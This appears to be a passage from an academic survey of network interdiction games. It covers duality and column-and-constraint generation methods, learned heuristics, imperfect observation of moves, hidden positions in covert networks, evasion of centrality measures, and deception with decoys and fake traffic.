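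Such a rewriting is possible when the defender's response is a linear programme, which is a problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and variables that can take fractional values. Every linear programme has a dual, a second linear programme with the same optimal value. The dual of a maximisation is a minimisation. For example, the dual of maximum flow is the problem of finding the smallest cut.

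Suppose a source and a sink are connected through two nodes, A and B. The attacker can remove one of the five arcs, and the operator then reroutes the flow. Before the attack, the network carries its maximum of 7 units.

| Arc | Capacity | Flow before the attack | Flow left before rerouting | Flow left after rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source to A | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Source to B | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
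| A to B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| A to sink | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B to sink | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

A myopic attacker removes the busiest arc, which runs from the source to A, but the operator then sends 5 units through B. The best attack removes the arc from B to the sink.

To find this attack without trying every arc, let s_i be 1 if node i is on the source side of a cut and 0 if it is on the sink side. Let u_ij be the capacity of the arc from i to j, let y_ij be 1 if the attacker removes it, and let x_ij be 1 if it counts towards the capacity of the cut. The attacker solves

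minimise the sum of u_ij x_ij over all arcs,

subject to x_ij ≥ s_i − s_j − y_ij and x_ij ≥ 0 for every arc,

with s = 1 at the source, s = 0 at the sink, and at most one y_ij equal to 1.

The first constraint forces x_ij to be 1 when an arc leads from the source side to the sink side, unless the attacker has removed that arc. The original problem was to find the attack that minimizes the maximum flow. The dual replaces the maximum over flows with a minimum over cuts, so the whole problem becomes a single minimization, and a standard solver can choose the attack and the cut together.

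The example has four possible cuts:

| Nodes on the source side | Arcs across the cut | Capacity | Capacity after the best removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 6 + 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Source, A | 5 + 4 + 2 | 11 | 6 |
| Source, B | 6 + 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Source, A, B | 2 + 5 | 7 | 2 |

The attacker achieves the smallest final capacity, 2, by removing the arc from B to the sink. The solver's problem is still NP-complete because each y_ij is a yes-or-no choice, but solvers can often discard large groups of these choices at once.

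An older version multiplies each capacity by (1 − y_ij) in the objective. This creates products of two variables, which need extra constraints before a linear solver can handle them. Another approach leaves the attacked arc in place but subtracts 1 from the operator's objective for each unit of flow on it. Each delivered unit adds 1, so the operator gains nothing by using the arc.

Duality also works when the players have different aims, but less reliably. The attacker's problem must include both the follower's original variables and the dual ones, with constraints that keep the two consistent. A common way to write these constraints needs an upper limit on the dual variables. Kleinert and colleagues warn that people often pick a value such as a million without justification, and that checking whether a limit is valid is NP-hard in general. A limit that is too low can exclude the true best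 response, so the solver may report the wrong attack as optimal. Some solvers avoid the limit by branching on which constraints hold with equality. In tests that Kleinert and colleagues cite, methods for linear followers solved 1,051 of 1,077 problems within an hour, some with thousands of variables.

### Adding responses only when they matter

Duality fails when the defender's response includes yes-or-no choices, because the dual then generally gives only a bound on the defender's result. In the model by Kosmas and colleagues, for example, the defender reroutes flow and chooses which new arcs to open. If the arcs differ in cost and capacity, that choice includes the NP-hard knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

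For any fixed set of new arcs, however, only rerouting remains, and this has a dual. The attacker could therefore write one copy of the cut constraints for every set of arcs the defender might open, but there are far too many sets. Column-and-constraint generation starts with a short list of these restructuring plans and repeats three steps:

1. Find the attack that leaves the least flow if the defender can use only the plans on the list. This flow is a lower bound on the true answer, because the real defender has more options.
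2. Find the defender's best response to that attack among all plans. The resulting flow is an upper bound, because the attacker can certainly hold the flow to that level.
3. If the lower bound equals the lowest upper bound so far, stop. Otherwise, add the new response to the list and start again.

Suppose the police can arrest two dealers in the earlier network of three distributors and five dealers, and the list starts with the plan to open nothing.

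| Round | Best attack against the list | Lower bound | Defender's best response | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrest both small dealers | 14 | Link the middle distributor to two large dealers | 21 |
| 2 | Arrest two large dealers | 15 | No useful new link | 15 |

The first round produces the myopic plan and its over-optimistic forecast. The second round accounts for the new links, and the upper and lower bounds meet at 15. The police never have to work out the best responses to the other possible attacks.

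If the police stop after the first round, they know that no attack can push the flow below 14 and that they have an attack that reduces it to 21. The relative gap, (21 − 14)/21, is 33%. With enough time the gap always closes, because there are finitely many attacks and the bounds meet as soon as the algorithm selects the same attack twice.

Kosmas and colleagues improved how the algorithm reuses plans from earlier rounds. The defender can carry out the whole first-round plan only if the police arrest two of the middle distributor's dealers. If they arrest only one, an earlier method by Yue and colleagues discards the plan and predicts a flow of 18, while the newer method keeps the one new link that is still allowed and correctly predicts 25. The answer here is the same either way, but in larger networks the earlier method wastes rounds on attacks that look good only because it has discarded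 a relevant plan. The improvement requires that removing some links from an allowed plan always leaves an allowed plan.

### How long the exact methods take

Kosmas and colleagues ran both methods on a laptop with a two-hour limit, using their drug networks with 200 users. Their method solved 247 of 250 cases. The other three all allowed outside recruits and had remaining gaps of 0.6%, 0.9% and 7.9%.

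The comparison with the earlier method covers 100 of these cases. When only existing members could form new links, the new method solved all 50 cases and the earlier one solved 36. With outside recruits, the new method solved 47 and the earlier one solved 9. The earlier method left gaps of 9% to 69% in the cases with recruits that it didn't finish. In one case without recruits, the new method needed two plans and 97 seconds, while the earlier one needed ten plans and 70 minutes.

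The earlier method solved 36 of the cases without recruits and was faster than the new method in 12 of them, usually when both needed about the same number of plans. Keeping parts of old plans makes each round slower, so the new method is faster overall only if it needs fewer rounds. Kosmas and colleagues also programmed their own version of the earlier method and left out a step that doesn't help with this problem, so the results may not hold for other games.

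The new method solved 97 of these 100 cases and needed at most 12 plans for each one it solved. Most of the defender's possible responses therefore did not affect the choice of attack. The number of nodes does not reliably predict the running time, since the pessimistic critical-arc model could take over an hour on a graph with only 22 nodes.

Other exact methods use the same pair of bounds. *Improved x-space Algorithm for Min-Max Bilevel Problems* (Tanınmış, Aras and Altınel, 2020) studies a game in which one player protects people in a social network and the other then chooses where to start spreading misinformation. To keep the spread below a given level, the first player must block every known response that would exceed it. This turns the lower-bound step into a covering problem, for which quick heuristics exist. Beck and colleagues check responses during a single search instead of restarting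 it each round. Whenever a candidate attack would do worse than the solver's estimate, they add a constraint that corrects the estimate.

### What faster methods give up

A heuristic looks for a good attack without proving that it is the best. The simplest is the greedy heuristic, which chooses the best single target, then the best target to add to it, and so on. In the hub example, a greedy attacker with two cuts starts with C, the best single cut, and so misses the best pair, A and B.

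Some learned methods choose targets in a similar way. *Heuristic algorithms for the stochastic critical node detection problem* (2025) trains a graph neural network to score nodes by how critical they are. One version deletes the k highest-scoring nodes all at once, while another deletes one node at a time, recalculating the scores after each deletion. Training starts on small graphs, then moves to larger ones. *Network Interdiction Goes Neural* (2024) applies a graph neural network to interdiction, but concludes that the method doesn't yet perform or generalise well enough to be a reliable solver.

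Another approach is to train a model to predict the value of the defender's best response. Elrefaei, Hua and colleagues (2026) test this in *Graph4BiLO* on knapsack interdiction, in which the attacker removes some items and the defender packs the most valuable selection of the rest that fits. They train a neural network to predict the value of that selection, translate the network into constraints, and use a standard solver to choose the attack. They then compute the defender's true best response, so the reported result is correct for the chosen attack even if the prediction was wrong.

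The table gives the follower's average profit, which the leader wants to keep low, and the average time over ten test problems of each size. MibS is a general exact solver, run with a one-hour limit. Neur2BiLO is an earlier learned method that uses a separate neural network for each problem size, while Graph4BiLO uses one for all sizes.

| Items | MibS | Neur2BiLO | Graph4BiLO |
|---|---|---|---|
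| 20 | 0.55 in 48 minutes | 0.54 in 0.1 seconds | 0.58 in 30 seconds |
| 40 | 1.81 in 1 hour | 0.97 in 0.1 seconds | 0.99 in 17 minutes |
| 100 | 6.68 in 1 hour | 2.62 in 0.2 seconds | 2.66 in 1 hour |

With 40 or more items, both learned methods found much better attacks than the exact solver did before it ran out of time. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage because it leaves out exact methods designed for knapsack interdiction, which Kleinert and colleagues describe.

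Graph4BiLO is slow because its neural network becomes part of the optimisation problem. With 100 items, the network can add nearly 29,000 yes-or-no variables to a problem in which the leader makes only 100 choices. But Graph4BiLO can handle problem sizes it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on problems with 20 items averaged about six seconds on problems with 60, and again found much better attacks than MibS.

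More accurate predictions didn't always lead to better attacks. In a test with smaller neural networks on 20 items, the network with the lowest prediction error held the follower's profit to 0.60, while a simpler and less accurate one held it to 0.54. The solver searches for attacks with a low predicted profit, so it can choose one whose profit the network has underestimated, and average accuracy is a poor guide to errors of that kind.

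None of these learned methods shows how far its attack is from the best one, so, like the tests of graph defences described earlier, they can make a network look safer than it is. An unfinished run of column-and-constraint generation can make the network look less safe than it is, because it gives a lower bound on the flow that remains after any attack in the model. The methods can also be combined, by using the flow under the defender's best response to a heuristic attack as the exact algorithm's starting upper bound.

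## Incomplete observation and incomplete knowledge

The exact methods above assume that the defender sees the whole attack and that the attacker can work out the defender's response. In practice, an alarm may fail, an analyst may receive a network only after someone has edited it, and an attacker may not know which spare links exist.

### What the defender sees

A defender may see every edit, only the altered graph, a noisy signal of the attack, or nothing. The table shows these cases for the hub example, in which the branches have 5, 3 and 1 nodes and only A and B have spares.

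| What the defender sees | Expected loss | Best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Every edit | 1 | Cut C |
| Only the altered graph | 1 | Cut C |
| An alarm that confuses A and B 10% of the time | 1 | Cut C |
| An alarm that confuses A and B 40% of the time | 1.58 | A or B at random |
| Nothing | 1.875 | A or B at random |

The defender needs to see only the altered graph when the loss depends only on the current network. The hub's operator, for example, can see which branch is disconnected without a record of the cut. Seeing the altered graph isn't enough when the loss depends on the original one, as in CD-GAME, where the defender tries to recover the original communities but sees only the edited links.

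Suppose a graph should have 20 links between two departments, and an attacker adds fake ones. The defender knows the correct number but not which links are real. It loses 3 for each fake link it keeps and 1 for each real link it deletes. With six fakes, the defender loses 18 by keeping all 26 links and 20 by deleting them, so it keeps them. With seven, it would lose 21 by keeping them, so it deletes them all. An attacker who gains only from fakes that remain therefore adds six. A defender who saw the edits would delete only the fakes and lose nothing.

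For the noisy alarm, let e be the probability that it names B after a cut to A, or A after a cut to B. A defender who always trusts the alarm loses 5e on average if the attacker cuts A and 3e if the attacker cuts B. The defender can do slightly better by sometimes activating spare A when the alarm names B. If the defender does this with probability 2e/(3 + 2e) in that case, both cuts cause an average loss of 15e/(3 + 2e). This loss is below 1 when e is less than 3/13, or about 23%, so the attacker still cuts C.

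### An attack that may go unseen

Now suppose the defender sees the cut with probability 1 − q. With probability q it learns nothing and has to choose a spare blindly. The attacker doesn't know in advance which will happen. If a blind defender activates spare A with probability s, the expected losses are

cut A: 5q(1 − s),

cut B: 3qs,

cut C: 1.

The first two are equal at s = 5/8, where both are 15q/8. The defender can therefore hold the loss to the larger of 1 and 15q/8. The attacker can guarantee the same amount, either by cutting C or by cutting A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8. The value of the game is

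max(1, 15q/8).

The attacker switches from C to the mix of A and B once q exceeds 8/15 (about 53%). This threshold is much higher than the 23% for false alarms because a defender who has missed the cut at least knows that it has no information.

The blind response matters even when the attacker always cuts C. At q = 0.5, the defender must activate spare A with a probability between 60% and 67%; otherwise the attacker would do better to cut A or B. When q is at most 1/3, the defender can activate spare A every time it is blind.

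An attacker who knew in advance whether the defender would be blind could cut C if the defender could see and use the mix if it couldn't. The average loss would then be 1 + 7q/8. At the threshold of q = 8/15, this is 1.47 instead of 1, the largest increase that advance knowledge gives at any q.

### Can slight noise destroy the value of moving first?

In a finite zero-sum game, the value changes continuously with the error rate, so a little noise changes it only slightly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argues that in other games even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

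Suppose an attacker taps one link or two, and the defender then keeps the network open or restricts traffic. The attacker's payoffs come from the version of Bagwell's example in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016). The defender's losses differ from the original numbers but create the same incentives.

| Attack | Response | Defender's loss | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
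| Tap one link | Keep open | 1 | 5 |
| Tap one link | Restrict | 2 | 3 |
| Tap two links | Keep open | 3 | 6 |
| Tap two links | Restrict | 2 | 4 |

A defender who sees the attack leaves traffic unrestricted after one tap and restricts it after two, so the attacker taps one link and gets a payoff of 5. If the defender can't see the attack, the attacker does better with two taps whatever the defender does. The defender expects this and restricts traffic, so the attacker gets 4.

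Suppose the defender now receives a signal that is right 99% of the time. If the attacker always tapped one link and the defender knew it, the defender would dismiss any signal of two taps as an error and stay open. The attacker could then tap two links and get a payoff of 6. Always tapping one link is therefore not part of any equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one from simultaneous play, in which the attacker taps two links and the defender restricts traffic regardless of the signal. The same argument works for any error rate above zero.

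Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. When the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. In the example, the attacker taps one link 99% of the time and two links 1% of the time. A signal of two taps is then equally likely to be a false report of one (0.99 × 0.01) or a true report of two (0.01 × 0.99). The defender is therefore indifferent about restricting traffic and does so after 51% of such signals. This makes the attacker indifferent between one tap and two, with an expected payoff of 4.99. As the error rate falls to zero, the payoff approaches 5.

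Turocy's calculations show that such an equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time. There is also a third equilibrium, in which the attacker rarely taps just one link and gets 4.01. Both outcomes are therefore possible in equilibrium, and the dispute is about which one to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory of equilibrium selection that favors the one with a payoff near 5.

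In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested this question with students in a laboratory. Each version of the experiment had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played a similar game for five rounds with changing partners. The table shows how many leaders chose the Stackelberg move, which corresponds to tapping one link.

| Error rate of the signal | First round | Fifth round |
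|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With experience, the leaders in both noisy versions moved towards the Stackelberg outcome and away from Bagwell's prediction. The followers, however, doubted the signal less often than the mixed equilibrium requires. When it indicated the other move, they should have treated it as false 49% of the time at the 1% error rate and 38% of the time at the 10% rate. Over the five rounds they did so 22% and 15% of the time. The leaders kept their advantage largely because the followers usually believed the signal.

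The reply to Bagwell extends to most but not all games. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in generic games at least one subgame perfect outcome still holds approximately when commitments are observed with a little noise. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, gives an exception in which leaders must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price.

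A similar problem arises if checking the attack lowers the defender's payoff, because a defender who is already sure of the attack won't check. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including Stackelberg's model of competing firms, a small loss from checking leaves payoffs the same as if the follower couldn't see the leader's move. The tapping example is less fragile. If checking lowers the defender's payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker's payoff is still 5. In that equilibrium, the attacker taps one link 90% of the time, and the defender checks half the time and otherwise stays open.

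### When an attacker wants to be seen

In a zero-sum game, an attacker never gains from being seen, but in other games being seen can help an attacker who benefits from showing restraint. The attacker in the tapping example gets 5 if the defender can count the taps and 4 if it can't. Similarly, the jammer in the earlier worked case earns 1/8 if the defender can measure the jamming power and 0 if it can't, because the jammer then has no reason to hold back and the defender expects this.

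A leader whose move is partly visible doesn't always get a payoff between its simultaneous and Stackelberg payoffs. *The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, studies leaders who can commit only to certain sets of actions. If the sets are intervals that don't overlap, the leader's payoff does lie between the two. With other sets, the leader may do worse than in any equilibrium of simultaneous play.

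### A visible network with a hidden position

Some decisions are partly public and partly secret. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) introduces solution concepts for security games in which the attacker observes only some aspects of the defender's actions. In *A Game of Hide and Seek in Networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2019), the leader of a covert organisation designs a network that others can see, then secretly chooses where in it to hide.

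The hider first links n nodes in any pattern. The seeker sees the network but not where the hider is. Each player then independently chooses a node. The seeker removes its chosen node and captures the hider if the hider is there or at a neighbouring node. A captured hider loses β. A hider who escapes gets f(x), where f is an increasing function and x is the number of nodes still connected to the hider's node, including that node. The game is zero-sum.

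More links keep the network together but expose more of it to each search. Two designs balance these effects best when the hider wants a connected network:

| Network | Chance of capture | Nodes left after an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 3/n | n − 1 |
| Core-periphery | 2/n | n − 2 |

In a cycle, every node has two neighbours, so each search covers 3 of the n possible hiding places. Both players choose uniformly at random. Removing one node leaves the others connected in a line.

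In a core-periphery network with an even number n of nodes, half of the nodes form a core that stays connected when it loses any one node. Each core node has one outer node attached to it. The hider picks an outer node at random and the seeker picks a core node at random. The search succeeds if the two are linked, which happens with probability 2/n. Bloch and colleagues show that no connected network gives a lower chance of capture. If the search fails, the network loses the core node the seeker picked and the outer node attached to it.

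The hider prefers the cycle if

(1 − 3/n) f(n − 1) − 3β/n > (1 − 2/n) f(n − 2) − 2β/n.

Multiplying by n and collecting the terms in β gives the condition

(n − 3) f(n − 1) − (n − 2) f(n − 2) > β.

The left side measures the value to the hider of keeping one more node, adjusted for the greater chance of capture. For 12 nodes and f(x) = x, it is 99 − 100 = −1, so the core-periphery network is better for every β. For f(x) = x², it is 1,089 − 1,000 = 89, so the cycle is better when β is below 89. In general, the cycle can be better only if the value of connections grows quickly with network size.

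The hider can also leave some nodes isolated, and the condition then uses the number of linked nodes in place of n. If the penalty for capture is large enough, the hider does best with no links at all. With 12 nodes, f(x) = x and a penalty of 200, the core-periphery network gives the hider an expected payoff of −25. Twelve isolated nodes give −15.75, because the chance of capture is only 1/12.

Extra links can be harmless to a hider who avoids the nodes they join. In a cycle of 12 nodes, the hider can choose every third node as a possible hiding place and add links among the other eight. Each search still covers at most one of the four hiding places, so the chance of capture remains 1/4. The seeker knows the whole network in this game, but Bloch and colleagues allow only one search, and they expect that allowing more would make the game much harder to solve.

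### An analyst who chooses how to rank people

Analysts often look for the leader of a group by ranking its members with a centrality measure. Degree counts a node's links. Closeness favours nodes with short distances to everyone else, and betweenness favours nodes that lie on many shortest paths. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links to important nodes. A terrorist or an opposition blogger may change a few links to avoid ranking first.

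Waniek, Woźnica and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Evasion of Centrality Measures*, model this as a game between an evader and a seeker. The evader can drop links of its own and ask its neighbours to link to each other, within a budget. Its payoff is

φ × (gain from a lower rank) + (1 − φ) × (gain or loss of influence),

where φ is its type. The seeker knows the probability of each type but not which one it faces, which makes this a Bayesian game.

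The seeker is the leader, even though the evader edits the network before the seeker ranks the nodes. The seeker commits to a probability of using each centrality measure, and the evader chooses its edits knowing those probabilities. The later journal version, *Hiding from Centrality Measures* (Waniek, Woźnica and colleagues), describes the evader as observing the measure itself, but in the equations of both versions the evader responds only to the probabilities. The difference matters because the seeker would gain nothing by randomising if the evader could see its exact choice.

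Waniek and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given budget of edits lets the evader drop below a given number of other nodes. This holds for rankings by degree, closeness and betweenness. For degree, they give a fast method that needs at most twice the minimum number of edits. On small networks, they could list every option, and there were 10,902 for the network behind the September 11 attacks, with 36 people and a budget of four edits. For all but 205 of these, some other option did at least as well on every measure of rank and influence.

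In the zero-sum games of the 2021 experiments, the seeker's best measure did less than 1% better than the others against the evader's equilibrium edits. This doesn't mean that a seeker can safely use the same measure every time. In simultaneous play, the hub's two spares also do equally well against the attacker's equilibrium mix, but a defender who always used the same one would lose more once the attacker adapted. Testing whether a single measure is safe would require fixing each measure in turn and letting the evader adapt to it.

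The choice mattered much more when the seeker cared about the evader's rank but not its influence. The table gives the average probability that the seeker used each measure in that version.

| Network | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free (a few nodes have very many links) | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Small-world (tight groups with some shortcuts) | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
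| Random | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| September 11 attacks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Madrid bombings | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Bali bombings | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Facebook | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Twitter | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

Degree works well on scale-free networks because the evader starts with so many links that dropping a few makes little difference. Waniek and colleagues recommend eigenvector centrality as generally the most reliable choice, although the seeker never used it on the Bali or Twitter networks. In these tests the evader could use only variants of one heuristic, which removes a link to a neighbour and connects that neighbour to several of the evader's other neighbours. An evader with more options might defeat eigenvector centrality.

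The journal version returns to the zero-sum game and uses larger networks. On most of the real networks, the seeker relied almost entirely on one measure, though the measure differed between networks. Evaders of different types usually made the same edits, mostly removing links. On random networks of 100,000 nodes, with a budget of 12 edits, evaders most often removed three links and added nine. The variants hid the evader about equally well, but those that added more links preserved more of its influence.

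### When the attacker doesn't know the response

The evader's type is an example of uncertainty about the other side's goals. An attacker who moves first may also be unsure about the defender's goals, budget or competence. In the hub example, the operator might not care about branch A, might have no working spare, or might activate the wrong one. Whatever the reason, if branch A stays disconnected with a probability above 1/5, cutting it causes an expected loss of more than 1, so an attacker who wants the largest expected loss prefers it to cutting C.

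Models of imperfect rationality often assume that mistakes are less likely when they cause larger losses. In quantal response models, one common rule gives each option a probability proportional to exp(−λ × loss), where a larger λ means a more careful defender. After a cut to A, the wrong spare loses 5 nodes, so the defender chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(5λ)). At λ = 0.2, this probability is 27%, and the expected loss is 1.34 nodes for a cut to A and 1.06 for a cut to B, so the attacker cuts A. At λ = 0.3, the losses are 0.91 and 0.87, and the attacker returns to C. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that replacing full rationality with quantal response also restores the value of moving first when observing the first move reduces the second mover's payoff.

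A Bayesian model requires a probability for each kind of defender, while a worst-case model requires only a list of the possible kinds and selects the attack with the best guaranteed result. Suppose the operator has spares for two of the three branches, but the attacker doesn't know which two. If all three possibilities are equally likely, the expected losses from cutting A, B and C are 5/3, 1 and 1/3, so a Bayesian attacker cuts A. In the worst case, the operator can repair whichever link the attacker cuts, so no single cut guarantees any loss.

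The worst-case attacker can do better by randomising. If it cuts A, B and C with probabilities 3/23, 5/23 and 15/23, the expected loss is 15/23, or about 0.65, whichever spare is missing. Randomising helps even though the defender sees the attack, because it protects the attacker against not knowing which spare is missing. However, if the Bayesian probabilities are right, this mix causes an expected loss of only 0.65 instead of 5/3.

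An attacker's private information also weakens Bagwell's argument, which relies on the defender already knowing what the attacker will do. If the defender doesn't know the attacker's goals or costs, the defender can learn something new from even a noisy signal. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* examines this combination.

### Deception

A player can also create false beliefs on purpose. *Deception Tactics for Network Interdiction* (Salmerón, 2012) models the placement of checkpoints and sensors to catch smugglers. The planner, whom Salmerón calls the defender, can use concealed checkpoints and decoys as well as ordinary visible checkpoints. The planner moves first, and the smuggler responds to what is visible.

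Suppose three routes are worth 6, 5 and 1 to a smuggler, who gets nothing if a checkpoint stops the shipment. The planner has one real checkpoint. If the planner puts it in plain view on the best route, the smuggler takes the second and earns 5. If the planner also puts a convincing decoy on the second route, the smuggler takes the third and earns 1.

The decoy is less useful against a smuggler who knows that one of the two checkpoints is fake. The planner's best plan is then to put the real checkpoint on the best route with probability 6/11, so that the smuggler earns 30/11, or about 2.73, on average from either route. Hiding the real checkpoint and using no decoy gives the same result, so in this example a decoy is better than concealment only if the smuggler believes it is real.

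The planner can also combine decoys and concealment by putting a decoy on the best route and a hidden checkpoint on the second-best. A smuggler who believes what he sees takes the second-best route and earns nothing, but one who has guessed the plan drives past the decoy and earns 6.

An attacker who moves first can mislead the defender in the same way. In the hub example, the attacker might cut A and trigger an alarm for B. A defender who trusts the alarm activates the wrong spare and loses five nodes. A defender who can't see the cut directly but knows that the attacker controls the alarm ignores the alarm and holds the average loss to 15/8.

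*Deceptive routing in relay networks* (2012) uses deception to defend against jamming. The sources send fake traffic along a separate path, and the jammer spends part of its resources on that traffic instead of the real flow. The method relies on the jammer choosing targets strategically, so it would be less effective against one that picked links without looking at the traffic.
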